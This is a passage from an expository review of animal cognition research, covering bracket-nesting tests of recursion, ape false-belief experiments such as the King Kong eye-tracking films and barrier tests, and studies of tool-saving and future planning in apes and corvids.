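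*Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians* (Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues, 2020) solved this problem with brackets, whose shapes and colours show which ones belong together. The study tested 10 American adults, 37 Tsimane' adults from Bolivia, 50 American children aged three to five and three rhesus macaques. The participants saw four brackets in random places and learned to touch them in the order { ( ) }. They then learned { [ ] }. Finally, they saw the two inner pairs, ( ) and [ ], together for the first time. The experimenters accepted any order on these trials, so nobody could learn a correct answer from them.

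A participant who had learned only that open brackets come before closed ones should choose ( [ ] ) and ( [ ) ] equally often. One who had learned only which bracket comes directly after which should choose [ ]. A preference for ( [ ] ) would suggest that the participant had noticed the nesting.

Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, gave two carrion crows the same test.

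| Group | Nested order, as a share of all responses | Nested order, as a share of nested and crossed responses |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | 93% | 93% |
| Tsimane' adults | 63% | 74% |
| American children | 43% | 72% |
| Macaques at first | 26% | 48% |
| Macaques after more training | 25% | 72% |
| Crows | 38% | 68% |
| Expected by chance | 8% | 50% |

At first, the macaques were as likely to cross the pairs as to nest them. After they had learned two more lists, which took about 1,800 trials each, two of the three clearly preferred nesting. The third usually put the pairs side by side. When Ferrigno and colleagues then tried 30 lists of completely new brackets, only one macaque, Beyoncé, reliably nested more often than she crossed.

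The macaques needed far more training than the humans. They took an average of 1,368 trials to learn each of the original lists, whereas a child only had to get three out of five trials right before moving on. Yet a statistical model of the responses after the extra training estimated that one macaque, Beyoncé, used a recursive strategy more often than 67% of the human participants. If she was using recursion, then macaques can learn it, and humans differ from them in how readily they learn it.

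### Could the animals succeed without nesting?

With two pairs, the test depends on a single choice. An animal that has touched ( and then [ must choose between ] and ), and whichever is left goes last. During training, ] always came straight after [, so the animal could choose it out of habit. An animal that learned to touch the open brackets first and then followed this habit could produce ( [ ] ) without understanding that one pair is inside the other.

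The experimenters had also drawn a border around every closing bracket, which would make it easier to learn to leave those until last. The psychologist Arnaud Rey raised this objection in Scientific American's *Crows Perform Yet Another Skill Once Thought Distinctively Human*. He thinks simple associations can probably explain this ability even in humans.

Rey, Perruchet and Fagot had reported similar behaviour in baboons ten years earlier, in *Centre-embedded structures are a by-product of associative learning and working memory constraints*. They trained baboons intensively to associate pairs of shapes, and the baboons then put their responses in a centre-embedded order without being taught to. When an animal sees two shapes in turn, the second is fresher in its memory, so it may respond to the second shape's partner first. This would produce a nested order without a mechanism for nesting.

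Liao and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by using three pairs. The crows learned two lists of six brackets and then saw new combinations of the same pairs. They nested all three pairs on 43% of trials, compared with less than 1% expected by chance, and hardly ever crossed them. The crows therefore weren't just choosing open brackets first, since that would have produced many crossed responses.

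The most useful trials combined pairs that had been in the same position in different lists. If a crow saw both outer pairs and a middle pair, for example, none of the open brackets had ever come right before its partner, so the crow couldn't rely on habit to choose which one to close first. The crows nested correctly on 31% of these trials, compared with 65% of trials in which every pair kept its old position. But eight of the 12 possible combinations included an inner pair, whose brackets had always been next to each other, so the 31% is good evidence against the simplest explanations but doesn't measure only nesting.

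A better test would be to train crows with two pairs and see whether they could nest three without further training. Liao and colleagues decided against this because even children struggle to extend a nested pattern to a greater depth. *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* (Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey, 2025) found that adults can do it, although they learned crossed sequences more easily than nested ones.

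Baboons may find nested sequences easier than repeated ones. Malassis, Dehaene and Fagot, in *Baboons (Papio papio) Process a Context-Free but Not a Context-Sensitive Grammar*, tested 14 baboons on mirror sequences such as AB–BA and repeated sequences such as AB–AB. As the title indicates, the baboons could process the mirror sequences but not the repeated ones. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison with the human adults, but Rey's account could explain the baboons' results, since the second half of a mirror sequence starts with the most recent item and works backwards.

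### Can baboons see what is special about a square?

Dehaene and colleagues' best evidence that animals lack mental programs comes from a test with shapes. In *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons* (2021), Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues showed people and baboons six four-sided shapes at a time. Five were the same apart from their size and rotation, and the sixth had one corner out of place. The experimenters moved the corner by the same amount whether the other five were squares, parallelograms or irregular shapes.

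Humans, including French preschoolers and Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling, found the odd shape much more easily when the others had right angles, parallel sides or equal sides. The 20 baboons had learned to pick the odd one out with other pictures, such as flowers, but they did no better with regular shapes than with irregular ones, even after long training.

A computer model that recognises images by their visual features predicted the baboons' choices well. Educated adults' choices fitted a model that lists exact properties, such as whether two sides are parallel. The choices of preschoolers and Himba adults fell between these two patterns. Dehaene and colleagues conclude that all primates can compare shapes by appearance, but only humans also describe them with symbols.

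The model that fit human choices was a list of properties, though, and a list doesn't have to contain anything nested. So even if humans and baboons differ in kind on this test, the difference might be in noticing exact geometric properties rather than in recursion. Baboons are also monkeys, not apes, and the primatologist Frans de Waal told The New York Times that the results were striking but that researchers would have to test apes before calling the difference uniquely human.

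More recent results cast doubt on whether the advantage with regular shapes is even limited to primates. A 2025 paper in *Science Advances* reported that crows recognise geometric regularity, and Sablé-Meyer published a response in 2026. In July 2026, researchers who had compared models of how monkeys, preschoolers and adults represent shapes concluded that monkeys share geometric representations with humans. If either finding holds up, some animals have mental programs too, or the advantage isn't a reliable sign of them.

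### Bonobo calls

Researchers can look for recursion in animals' own communication without thousands of training trials. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend reported that wild bonobos combine calls compositionally, which means that the meaning of a combination depends on the meanings of its parts. "Red house" is compositional, but recursion also requires the ability to put that phrase inside a larger one, such as "the red house's door", and to repeat the process.

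The evidence about bonobos concerns pairs of calls. To show recursion, researchers would have to find bonobos treating a pair as a single unit and combining it with further calls by the same rule. The evidence about birds has a similar gap. Suzuki and Matsumoto (2024), replying to *No evidence for language syntax in songbird vocalizations*, defend their claim that a bird species can recognise two combined calls as one unit. Even if they are right, this does not show that the birds can combine that unit with further calls in the same way.

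### Does the human limit favour a difference of degree?

Humans aren't very good at centre-embedding either. Liao and colleagues note that most human sentences have no more than two levels of it, so people normally go no deeper than about three pairs of brackets. If recursion is supposed to be unlimited, nobody has ever seen the full ability in a human. A limited memory that is larger in humans might instead explain both species' behaviour.

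Some of the evidence supports this. Among 23 children in Ferrigno and colleagues' experiment, those who could repeat longer strings of numbers tended to nest the brackets more often, while age made little difference. The crows also became less consistent towards the end of a six-bracket sequence. Ferrigno and colleagues estimated that the macaques would have nested on 38% of trials instead of 26% if they had carried out their intended strategies without slips. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi argue more generally that greater information capacity can make new abilities possible.

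But a limit on depth doesn't show whether two species use the same mechanism. A calculator with a small memory can still multiply, and it does so differently from someone who has memorised a few answers. People can go well beyond two levels when the new phrases come at the end, as with the dog on the sidewalk, or when they have pen and paper. In centre-embedding, they seem to be limited by how many unfinished clauses they can remember rather than how many times they can apply the rule.

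Humans and other animals may also differ in the type of memory they have. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) showed four bonobos two coloured screens, one after the other, and rewarded them for telling one particular order from the alternatives. None had learned to do so after at least 2,300 trials, while five students solved a version of the task almost immediately. In the bracket tests, everything stays in view, but a listener hears a sentence one word at a time. An ape that can't remember which of two things came first would struggle with "The mouse the cat chased ran" even if it could nest brackets well. Lind and colleagues think other animals may lack this memory for order, in which case the limit on apes would come from a difference in kind, but in memory rather than recursion.

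## Do great apes know that others can be wrong?

Penn and colleagues believed that apes' understanding of other minds is limited in the same way as their understanding of analogies and hidden causes. In 1978, long before that claim, Premack, who had trained Sarah, and his colleague Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. This is the ability to attribute mental states, such as wanting or believing something, to oneself and to others.

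It is hard to test whether an animal understands that others have beliefs, because so many beliefs are true. If you see someone put her keys in a drawer, you can predict from where the keys are that she will go back to the drawer, without considering her mind. But if somebody moves the keys while she is out, she has a false belief, and to predict what she will do you have to separate where the keys are from where she thinks they are.

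The usual test for children is the Sally–Anne task, which *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will think the marble is. The right answer is the basket, but children don't pass tests like this until they are about four.

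### What apes had shown by 2008

Thirty years after Premack and Woodruff's paper, Call and Michael Tomasello reviewed the evidence and concluded that chimpanzees do have a theory of mind but probably don't understand false beliefs, as Kano, Krupenye and colleagues recount in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019).

The evidence that apes track what others see and know came mainly from competitions over food. A low-ranking chimpanzee tends to go for food that a dominant one can't see or didn't see being hidden. Apes also seem to track goals. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person sat feeding a chimpanzee some metres away from a second bucket of food. When the person stood up and turned towards that bucket, the chimpanzee usually rushed there first. But if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from the same direction,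 the chimpanzee stayed put for longer, presumably because it expected the person to fetch the walkie-talkie.

Apes had repeatedly failed tests of false belief, most of which also involved choosing where to find food. Juliane Kaminski, Call and Tomasello stated the result in the title of a 2008 paper, "Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe".

### King Kong and the haystacks

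The first strong evidence to the contrary came from measuring where apes look. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) adapted a test that Victoria Southgate and colleagues had designed for two-year-olds. They showed apes short films and recorded their anticipatory looking (looking at a place before anything happens there).

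In one film, a man watches someone in a gorilla suit, whom the researchers called King Kong, hide in one of two haystacks. While the man is away fetching a stick from behind a door, King Kong runs off. The man comes back and walks towards the midpoint between the haystacks. If an ape watching expects him to act on his false belief, it should look at the haystack where he last saw King Kong.

The film had two versions. In one, King Kong moved from the first haystack to the second while the man was watching, so the man should expect to find him in the second. In the other, King Kong made the same move after the man had left, so the man should still expect him in the first. An ape that always looked at King Kong's first hiding place, or always at his last, would be right in only one version. The film also stopped before the man struck either haystack, so the apes could not learn from it how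 a mistaken person behaves.

Krupenye and colleagues tested 40 apes (19 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and seven orangutans). Thirty of them looked at one of the haystacks as the man approached, and 20 of those looked first at the one where he should expect King Kong. Apes looking at random would produce a result at least this lopsided about 10% of the time. In a second film, King Kong stole the man's stone and hid it under one of two boxes. Of the 22 apes that looked at a box, 17 looked first at the expected one, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The combined result for the 29 apes that saw both films was even stronger.

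The man might have given away where he was heading, so the researchers showed only his approaches and reaches to 12 people, who could not tell which side he would choose. Other results were weaker. When Krupenye and colleagues showed the haystack film to the same apes again, 19 looked first at the expected haystack and 12 at the other, not reliably better than chance. Before each test, the apes had also seen films in which the man knew where King Kong or the stone was and went to the right place. They tended to look there before he got there, but again not reliably. It is a little odd that apes would anticipate a mistaken man better than a well-informed one. Krupenye and colleagues suggest that some of the apes needed the earlier films to get used to the story.

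### Could a green shirt explain it?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thought the apes could have passed the test without treating the man as someone with a mind. He wore a bright green shirt, and the apes might have remembered which box the stone was under when the green patch was last on the screen. Seeing green again might have reminded them of that box and led them to look at it. Heyes calls this submentalizing, meaning that general processes such as memory and attention produce behavior that we attribute to mind-reading.

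She proposed testing this by replacing the characters with moving shapes. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) did so with 43 apes in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*. A green semicircle replaced the man, and a grey triangle replaced King Kong. The table compares the apes' first looks. For the semicircle, the "expected" place is where a person in its position would think the stone was.

| Film | Looked first at the expected place | Looked first at the other place | Share looking at the expected place |
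|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Haystacks, shown again to the same apes | 19 | 12 | 61% |
| Boxes | 17 | 5 | 77% |
| Boxes, with shapes instead of characters | 14 | 8 | 64% |

Krupenye and colleagues point out that the apes had no significant preference in the film with shapes. But 64% is about the same as the result from the haystack films, and with so few apes the gap between 64% and 77% could easily be chance. Looking times are somewhat better evidence against Heyes. The apes looked longer at the expected box when they watched the characters, but about equally at both boxes when they watched the shapes. Only 51% of the apes looked at either box in the film with shapes, compared with 73% in the original. These differences could mean that apes predict what people will do but not what shapes will do, or just that the apes found the shapes less interesting.

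### Helping someone with a false belief

An ape that understands false beliefs should be able to use that understanding when it deals with other individuals, as well as when it watches films. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 34 apes at Leipzig Zoo: 23 chimpanzees, six orangutans and five bonobos. All had learned to unlock two boxes for a human assistant.

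In the test, an experimenter put an object in one box. The assistant then moved it to the other box and locked both. Finally, the experimenter tugged at the first box, which was now empty, failed to open it and pushed both boxes towards the ape. What the experimenter seems to want depends on what he believes:

- If he was out of the room during the move, he presumably thinks the object is still in the first box and wants to get it. The helpful response is to unlock the other box.
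- If he watched the move, he knows the first box is empty, so he must want to open that box for some other reason. The helpful response is to unlock it.

The apes unlocked the box with the object on 76.5% of trials when the experimenter had a false belief and on 53.1% when he had a true one. They got a grape whichever box they chose, so the reward did not train them to choose one over the other.

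They passed only half of the test, though. When the experimenter knew the first box was empty, the apes should have preferred to open it for him, but they chose the two boxes about equally often. Buttelmann and colleagues think it may be hard to see why anyone would want to open an empty box. Sixteen-month-old infants had behaved the same way in an earlier version of the test.

The assistant's behaviour may also have affected the result. In the false-belief condition, she moved the object furtively, glancing at the door. Buttelmann and colleagues don't describe her doing this in the other conditions. Her furtiveness might have drawn the apes' attention to where the object had gone.

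### Rules about behaviour

Povinelli has a more general objection, related to his view that apes don't reason about unobservable physical causes either. An experimenter can give someone a false belief only by arranging something visible, such as having him leave the room. An ape could therefore learn how people behave after such events without attributing any belief to them. In this case, it would only need the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, as Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman had pointed out about infants. Krupenye and colleagues accept that this rule could in principle explain success on any test in which an object moves.

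A similar rule would explain the helping experiment. Suppose an ape has learned that someone who tugs at the place where he last saw an object wants that object. It should then fetch the object for an experimenter who missed the move, but it would have no reason to fetch it for one who saw the object go into the other box.

In 1998, Heyes had suggested a way round this problem that is now known as the goggles test. The subject tries on goggles that are either transparent or opaque, though both kinds look the same from outside. Researchers then test what the subject expects of someone else who is wearing them. Because the subject has never watched anybody act in these goggles, it can only know what the wearer can see from its own experience of wearing them.

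Chimpanzees had failed some versions of this test. They did not prefer to beg from a person whose visor they should have known was see-through. But when competing for food, they correctly tried to steal from behind an opaque screen rather than an identical-looking one they had previously seen through.

### The barrier test

Kano and colleagues combined the goggles test with the King Kong films. They assigned 47 apes to two groups. An experimenter spent about five minutes showing each ape objects beside and then behind a cloth barrier. The cloth was opaque for 23 apes, but the other 24 could see through it from close up. The two barriers looked identical from a distance.

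All the apes then watched the same film. A man saw King Kong hide an object under one of two boxes and then hurried behind the barrier. King Kong moved the object to the other box, took it out again and left with it. The man came back and reached towards a point between the boxes. Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque should expect him to try the first box. The other apes should think he had seen King Kong move the object and leave with it, so they should have no reason to expect him to choose one box over the other.

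The two groups did not differ reliably in where they looked first. Kano and colleagues also measured how long the apes looked at each box during the six seconds of reaching, and turned this into a score:

score = (time on first box − time on second box) / (time on first box + time on second box)

An ape that looked at the first box for three seconds and the second for one would score (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, and an ape with no preference would score 0. The 13 apes in the opaque group that looked at the boxes scored reliably above 0, while the 17 in the see-through group did not. A difference between the groups as large as the one Kano and colleagues found would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

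If the result is sound, it answers Heyes better than the film with shapes does, because both groups saw exactly the same shirt disappear and return. It also rules out the simplest rule about behaviour, because both groups saw the man go behind the same barrier and could not tell from the film alone where he had last seen the object.

Defenders of behaviour rules can still extend the rule. An ape might learn whether a barrier blocks the line between someone's eyes and an object, and then expect people to search where the object was when they last had a clear line to it. On this account, the ape understands lines of sight but not the experience of seeing. Kano and colleagues accept that their experiment can't exclude this. However, the rule now includes something the ape discovered about its own view and applied to somebody else. It is then unclear what such an ape would lack, apart from the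 inner experience of imagining what the other sees, which tests of behaviour are unlikely to detect.

Dogs seem to do worse. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that they failed a similar test.

### Wrong, or just out of touch?

Knowing that someone lacks information is simpler than knowing that he has a particular false belief. An ape might expect the man to make a mistake just because he doesn't know where the stone is. But this doesn't explain why apes would look at one box in particular, since the stone in the films was no longer in either box and choosing either one would have been a mistake.

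Buttelmann and colleagues tested the same idea with 29 of their apes. In a new condition, the experimenter left before the assistant had put the object anywhere, so he came back with no definite belief about where it was. In this condition, the apes opened the box containing the object on 50.1% of trials, compared with 72.0% when he had a false belief. They evidently weren't just assuming that anyone who doesn't know where an object is must be looking for it.

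Research on monkeys suggests that their understanding may be even simpler. Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2019), in *Do non-human primates really represent others' ignorance?*, tested the idea that primates connect other individuals with the facts those individuals are aware of, and that these connections break easily. Their rhesus macaques watched a person see a fruit go into one of two boxes. While the person's view was blocked, the fruit came out of its box and went straight back in. The person's belief was still true, so a monkey that understood beliefs should have expected her to reach for the right box. The monkeys no longer seemed to expect this. They behaved as if the movement had broken the connection between the person and the fruit, leaving them with no prediction about what she would do.

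If apes were limited in this way, they should have had no expectation about the man in the King Kong films either. So if the ape results are reliable, they count against this account, at least for apes.

There is more agreement that apes respond when someone lacks knowledge. In 2025 Luke Townrow and Krupenye reported a study in which three bonobos each worked with a human partner. Someone hid a treat under one of several cups, and the bonobo got it if the partner found it. The bonobos pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when the partner could not see where the treat went. They may have learned to point whenever something had blocked a person's view, but they at least used the difference to inform someone who needed it. The partner had no mistaken belief about the treat, so the study is evidence about ignorance and not about false belief.

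### How reliable is anticipatory looking?

The method that Krupenye and Kano adapted has not always worked with humans. Two laboratories repeated Southgate's experiment with toddlers in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021). They concluded that it does not reliably get two-year-olds to predict what someone will do, so it can't show whether the children understand false beliefs. Other teams have had the most difficulty with the version in which the object moves only after the person has left. In some of those studies, participants looked more at the wrong place than the right one, perhaps because the object had been there last.

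A much larger project, ManyBabies 2, has started with the easier question of whether viewers' anticipatory looking depends on whether the person they are watching knows where something is. According to the DFG, Germany's main public research funder, 47 laboratories in 17 countries tested 709 toddlers and 727 adults. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), the 703 adults analysed clearly looked differently in the two cases, but the results for the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, were "less conclusive". Since tests of hundreds of toddlers gave no clear result about knowledge and ignorance, it is reasonable to doubt what tests of 22 or 30 apes have shown about false beliefs.

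In 2020 Horschler, MacLean and Santos urged caution about the ape findings partly for this reason. Kano, Call and Krupenye (2020), in *Primates pass dynamically social anticipatory-looking false belief tests*, replied that the ape studies kept only the basic design of the toddler test, adding dramatic conflicts to hold the apes' attention and balancing the sides on which events occurred. They had also chosen the version that has been hardest to replicate in humans, and it worked with apes twice. Apes in the barrier test that had not seen that version before had an average looking score of 0.52, compared with 0.65 in the original study.

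Another team has since found that macaques also pass an anticipatory-looking test. But macaques fail false-belief tests that measure surprise, in which animals that track beliefs should look longer when someone acts against her own belief. Kano, Call and Krupenye suggest that the dull, live scenes in those tests often failed to hold the monkeys' attention. They may be right, but their explanation would be more convincing if someone measured the animals' attention and used it to predict which tests they would pass.

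The ape results are also less consistent than their headline findings suggest. In the haystack film, the apes' first looks leaned towards the expected place, but their looking times did not. Both measures leaned that way in the film with the boxes, but only looking times did in the film with the barrier. If either measure can count as success, apes with no understanding of beliefs have two chances to pass by luck. Kano and colleagues reply that the best measure may vary with the film, because looking times allow an ape longer to form an expectation. They could avoid the problem by choosing one measure for each film in advance.

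Many of the apes took part in more than one of these studies. Twenty of the 34 in the helping experiment were also in the King Kong study, and most of those in the barrier test had been in the King Kong study about three years earlier. Call co-authored all three studies. The helping experiment is valuable because it doesn't depend on eye movements, but a study by an independent team with different apes would add more evidence than showing another film to the same ones.

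### Minimal theory of mind

The philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly have proposed something between reading behaviour and understanding beliefs. In a minimal theory of mind, an observer keeps track of two relations between a person and an object:

- **Encountering** means that the object has been within the person's field of view.
- **Registering** means that the person is linked to the place where she last encountered the object, even if it has since moved.

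An observer can then expect people to act as if an object is where they last registered it. This is enough to predict where Sally will look for her marble. Tracking registrations is more flexible than following a single rule about searching, because the observer can combine a registration with different goals. Someone who wants the marble will go where she registered it, while someone who wants to avoid it will stay away from that place.

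But attributing a belief differs from tracking a registration, because we also consider how a person thinks of an object, which can matter more than where she last saw it. Suppose a ball is blue on one side and red on the other, and a woman wants a blue ball. She sees this ball go into the left-hand box with its blue side facing her, then roll across to the right-hand box with its red side facing her. She thinks there are two balls, so she will look for the blue one on the left. An observer who only tracks registrations will expect her to look on the right, because that is where she last saw this particular ball.

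Apperly and Butterfill think humans have a fast, inflexible system of this minimal kind from infancy, and that adults also have a slower one that can handle beliefs in general. Great apes might have only the first. On Macphail's definition that would be a difference in kind, even though apes and humans both predict that a man will search an empty haystack. A summary published with the 2016 paper by Krupenye and colleagues presented the result as a sign that humans differ from other species in degree. The result shows at most that apes and humans share some of this ability, and it doesn't settle what else humans have.

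Cantlon and Piantadosi see theory of mind as a continuum from predicting simple actions to working out complicated beliefs. They think non-human primates get part of the way along it, and that general abilities such as working memory and relational reasoning help determine how far a child gets. On this view, apes might fail a test with the two-coloured ball because they have too much to keep track of, and a simpler version should bring them closer to passing. If apes have only the minimal system, simplifying the test should not help, as long as success still depends on what the woman takes the ball to be. In 2019, Kano and colleagues called for tests of false beliefs about identity, because an ape that passed one could not have done so just by remembering where people last saw things.

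## Can other animals imagine the future and plan for it?

To understand that someone has a false belief, or to plan for next week, you have to keep in mind a situation that differs from the real one. Suddendorf and his fellow psychologist Michael Corballis argued in 1997, and again in 2007, that only humans have mental time travel, the ability to re-live past events and imagine future ones. They thought the two are linked because we imagine the future by rearranging pieces of what we remember.

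Many animals prepare for the future in ways that don't require imagining it. A young squirrel that stores nuts before its first winter may be acting on instinct, and a dog that runs to the door when someone picks up its lead may have learned that the sound of the lead comes before a walk.

Suddendorf and Corballis also discussed a narrower claim, the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which is that other animals can't act for a need they don't feel at the time. A thirsty chimpanzee will look for water, but on this hypothesis one that isn't thirsty won't carry water for later. People routinely act for future needs, as when they shop for food after a large lunch. The hypothesis is easier to test than mental time travel because it concerns what animals do rather than what they imagine.

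### What the mind needs to imagine a future

In 2007 Suddendorf and Corballis compared mental time travel to putting on a play, with each part of the production representing a mental ability. I use a picnic to illustrate each ability.

| Part of the production | Mental ability | Use in planning a picnic |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Working memory | Keeping the imagined scene in mind |
| Playwright | Combining familiar things in new ways | Picturing your friends in a park they have never visited |
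| Actors | Understanding yourself and other people | Expecting one friend to be late |
| Set | Understanding the physical world | Realising that the ice cream will melt |
| Director | Judging and revising what you imagine | Noticing that the plan could go wrong |
| Executive producer | Self-control | Saving the cake for the picnic |
| Broadcaster | Language | Telling everyone where to meet |

An animal might have several of the abilities needed for planning and still be unable to plan an event such as a picnic. Apes, for example, seem to understand something about other individuals' goals and about hidden causes. If planning depends on all these abilities working together, a small improvement in the weakest one could have a threshold effect, making a new kind of planning possible.

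Suddendorf later put more emphasis on nested scenario building, which means imagining alternative situations and embedding them in larger sequences of events. For example, you might think that if it rains you will eat indoors, in which case you will need to borrow chairs, so you should ask your neighbour tonight. This uses recursion, because one imagined situation becomes part of another. In his 2013 book *The Gap*, he traced most of what distinguishes human minds to this ability and to a strong drive to share our thoughts. His position is therefore closest to the model with several new capacities, which fits his complaint that Penn and colleagues had reduced everything to one trait.

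### Apes and ravens that save tools

In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Call tested whether orangutans and bonobos would save a tool for later. Lind describes the procedure in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018). The apes first learned to get a reward by putting a tube into an apparatus or by using a hook to reach a bottle. In the test, they could not get at the apparatus but could choose between the right tool and three useless objects. They then had to go to a waiting room while the experimenters cleared away any objects the apes had left behind. The apes came back an hour later, or 14 hours later in one experiment, and could get the reward if they had brought the right tool. They chose it more often than the 25% expected by chance.

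Mulcahy and Call tried to rule out the possibility that the apes had simply learned that carrying the tool earned a reward. In a final experiment, two new apes could get a reward for bringing the tool back, without having to use it. They brought it only 2 times out of 16. Lind objects that these apes had less chance to connect the tool with the reward, because they got the food long after picking up the tool and never used it on the apparatus during the test.

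Mathias and Helena Osvath reported in 2008 that chimpanzees and orangutans would choose a tool for later use over an immediate reward. The tool was similar to a straw, and the apes could use it to drink juice in another room.

Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath published a similar study of ravens in 2017. The ravens learned to put a stone into an apparatus for food and to trade a bottle cap with a person. They then chose the stone or cap from among useless objects, and had to wait 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use it. In some trials, the options also included a piece of dog food, but the ravens usually chose the object that would later get them something better.

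These experiments don't test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis well, because the animals probably wanted the food when they chose the tool. Some experiments with jays test it more directly. In 2007 Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Clayton reported that scrub-jays anticipate future needs independently of what they currently want, and Lucy Cheke and Clayton later reported similar behaviour in Eurasian jays. Lind points out that jays specialise in storing food, and thinks these results probably depend on inherited adaptations. Even so, a jay that prepares for a need it doesn't feel is a counterexample to the hypothesis, though it isn't good evidence that jays can imagine the future in general.

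The apes' behaviour between choosing a tool and using it also raises doubts. According to *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, none of the apes in the earlier experiments hid the tool from competitors or secured it against loss, and they often lost it. But the paper also cites wild orangutans that make short tools before climbing into a tree to extract seeds from its fruit, and it describes an orangutan that hung up a tool to use later.

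### How a tool can become valuable

Lind argues that the animals chose the tool because training had made it valuable to them. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. A rabbit that often hears a click just before it gets food will eventually work for the click alone. Whatever leads to the click can also become valuable to the rabbit.

Suppose a raven takes a bottle cap, sees a person it can trade with, hands over the cap and gets food. In Lind's model, each experience changes the value of a step by this rule:

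new value = old value + 0.2 × (value of what comes next − old value)

Lind gave the food a value of 6. To keep the example simple, let everything else start at 0 and ignore the small cost he assigned to each action. On the first trial, seeing the person leads to food, so its value rises by 0.2 × (6 − 0) = 1.2. Taking the cap gains nothing yet, because seeing the person was still worth 0 when the raven took it. On the second trial, taking the cap leads to something worth 1.2, so its value rises by 0.2 × (1.2 − 0) = 0.24. The values continue to grow with training:

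| Training trials | Value of seeing the person | Value of taking the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 4.43 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 5.36 | 3.75 |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 |

The ravens had at least 35 training trials with the cap. In Lind's model, after that many trials, taking the cap is worth almost as much as the food, and far more than the small treat, which Lind valued at 2. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Given the cap, the treat and three objects worth 0, the raven would take the cap about 97% of the time. It would only be choosing the most valuable thing in front of it, even if it appeared to be resisting temptation for the sake of the future. A delay of 17 hours would make little difference, since animals remember these values for a long time.

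Lind simulated the studies by Mulcahy and Call and by Kabadayi and Osvath, with 500 imaginary animals in each. The simulated animals usually chose the right objects, and the ravens did better than the apes, as in the real experiments. The ravens had more training and had learned beforehand that the other objects were useless. When Lind removed conditioned reinforcement from the model, the animals no longer learned to choose the tool, because taking it never led immediately to food.

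Lind's simulations show that the animals could have succeeded without imagining the future, but not that they did. The ravens did better with the stone than his model predicted, and he had to guess how much the animals valued each object at the start. He also didn't simulate the Osvaths' experiments with apes. But the animals earned food for correct choices throughout most of the two studies he did simulate, so they could have kept learning during the tests.

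A similar problem affects trading experiments with apes. *Great apes can defer exchange* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans could keep an object and trade it for food after a considerable delay. An earlier study had found that they couldn't, and Suddendorf and Corballis had cited it as evidence of poor foresight. The new result removes that evidence, but according to the paper, the apes might have chosen the object because they had often been rewarded for trading it.

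A better test would offer several tools that had been equally rewarding in the past and show the animal which one it would need later. The animal couldn't pass just by assigning each tool a fixed value. In 2020 a team that included both Suddendorf and Clayton reported that New Caledonian crows can plan for specific future tool use. An animal might still learn to associate the sight of each task with a particular tool, so experimenters would also need to test it with unfamiliar combinations.

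### One object, two exits

In the tool experiments, the animals already knew from training what was going to happen. Seed and Dickerson argue in *Future thinking* that such experiments leave out the uncertainty that makes the future hard to plan for. They were commenting on a test that Jonathan Redshaw and Suddendorf introduced in 2016. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. The reward can come out of either exit at the bottom, and the subject can't tell which. The only way to be sure of catching it is to put a hand under each exit.

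*Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare* explains why this is a useful test. It doesn't need complicated instructions, so it works with apes and children from different cultures. Each exit is equally likely, and using a second hand takes almost no effort, so there is no good reason to ignore either exit.

Two-year-olds usually covered only one exit, while most four-year-olds covered both from the first trial onward. The apes behaved like the two-year-olds. In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) report that across two studies, three of five chimpanzees and one of five orangutans covered both exits at some point, but all four went back to covering one. They think these apes never realised that covering both would guarantee success. That would fit Leahy and Carey's suggestion that apes imagine one possibility and treat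 it as a fact.

The apes might also have struggled for physical reasons. In *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes* (2018), Lambert and Osvath dropped rewards down two parallel tubes at once, so the chimpanzees could get both by covering both exits. They did so on only 24.4% of trials, even though nothing was uncertain. When a single reward could come out of either tube, they covered both exits on just 3.4% of trials. Three chimpanzees eventually learned to cover both exits almost every time when there were two rewards, but in a later experiment with one unpredictable reward, they did so on only 17% to 58% of trials. Covering both exits evidently doesn't come easily to chimpanzees, but they also had trouble with the uncertainty.

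Three-year-old children show a similar pattern. Suddendorf, Watson and colleagues (2020) found that the children tended to cover both exits when they knew an object would come out of each, but only one when they were unsure where an object would emerge. The same study found no evidence that three species of monkey could prepare for both possibilities.

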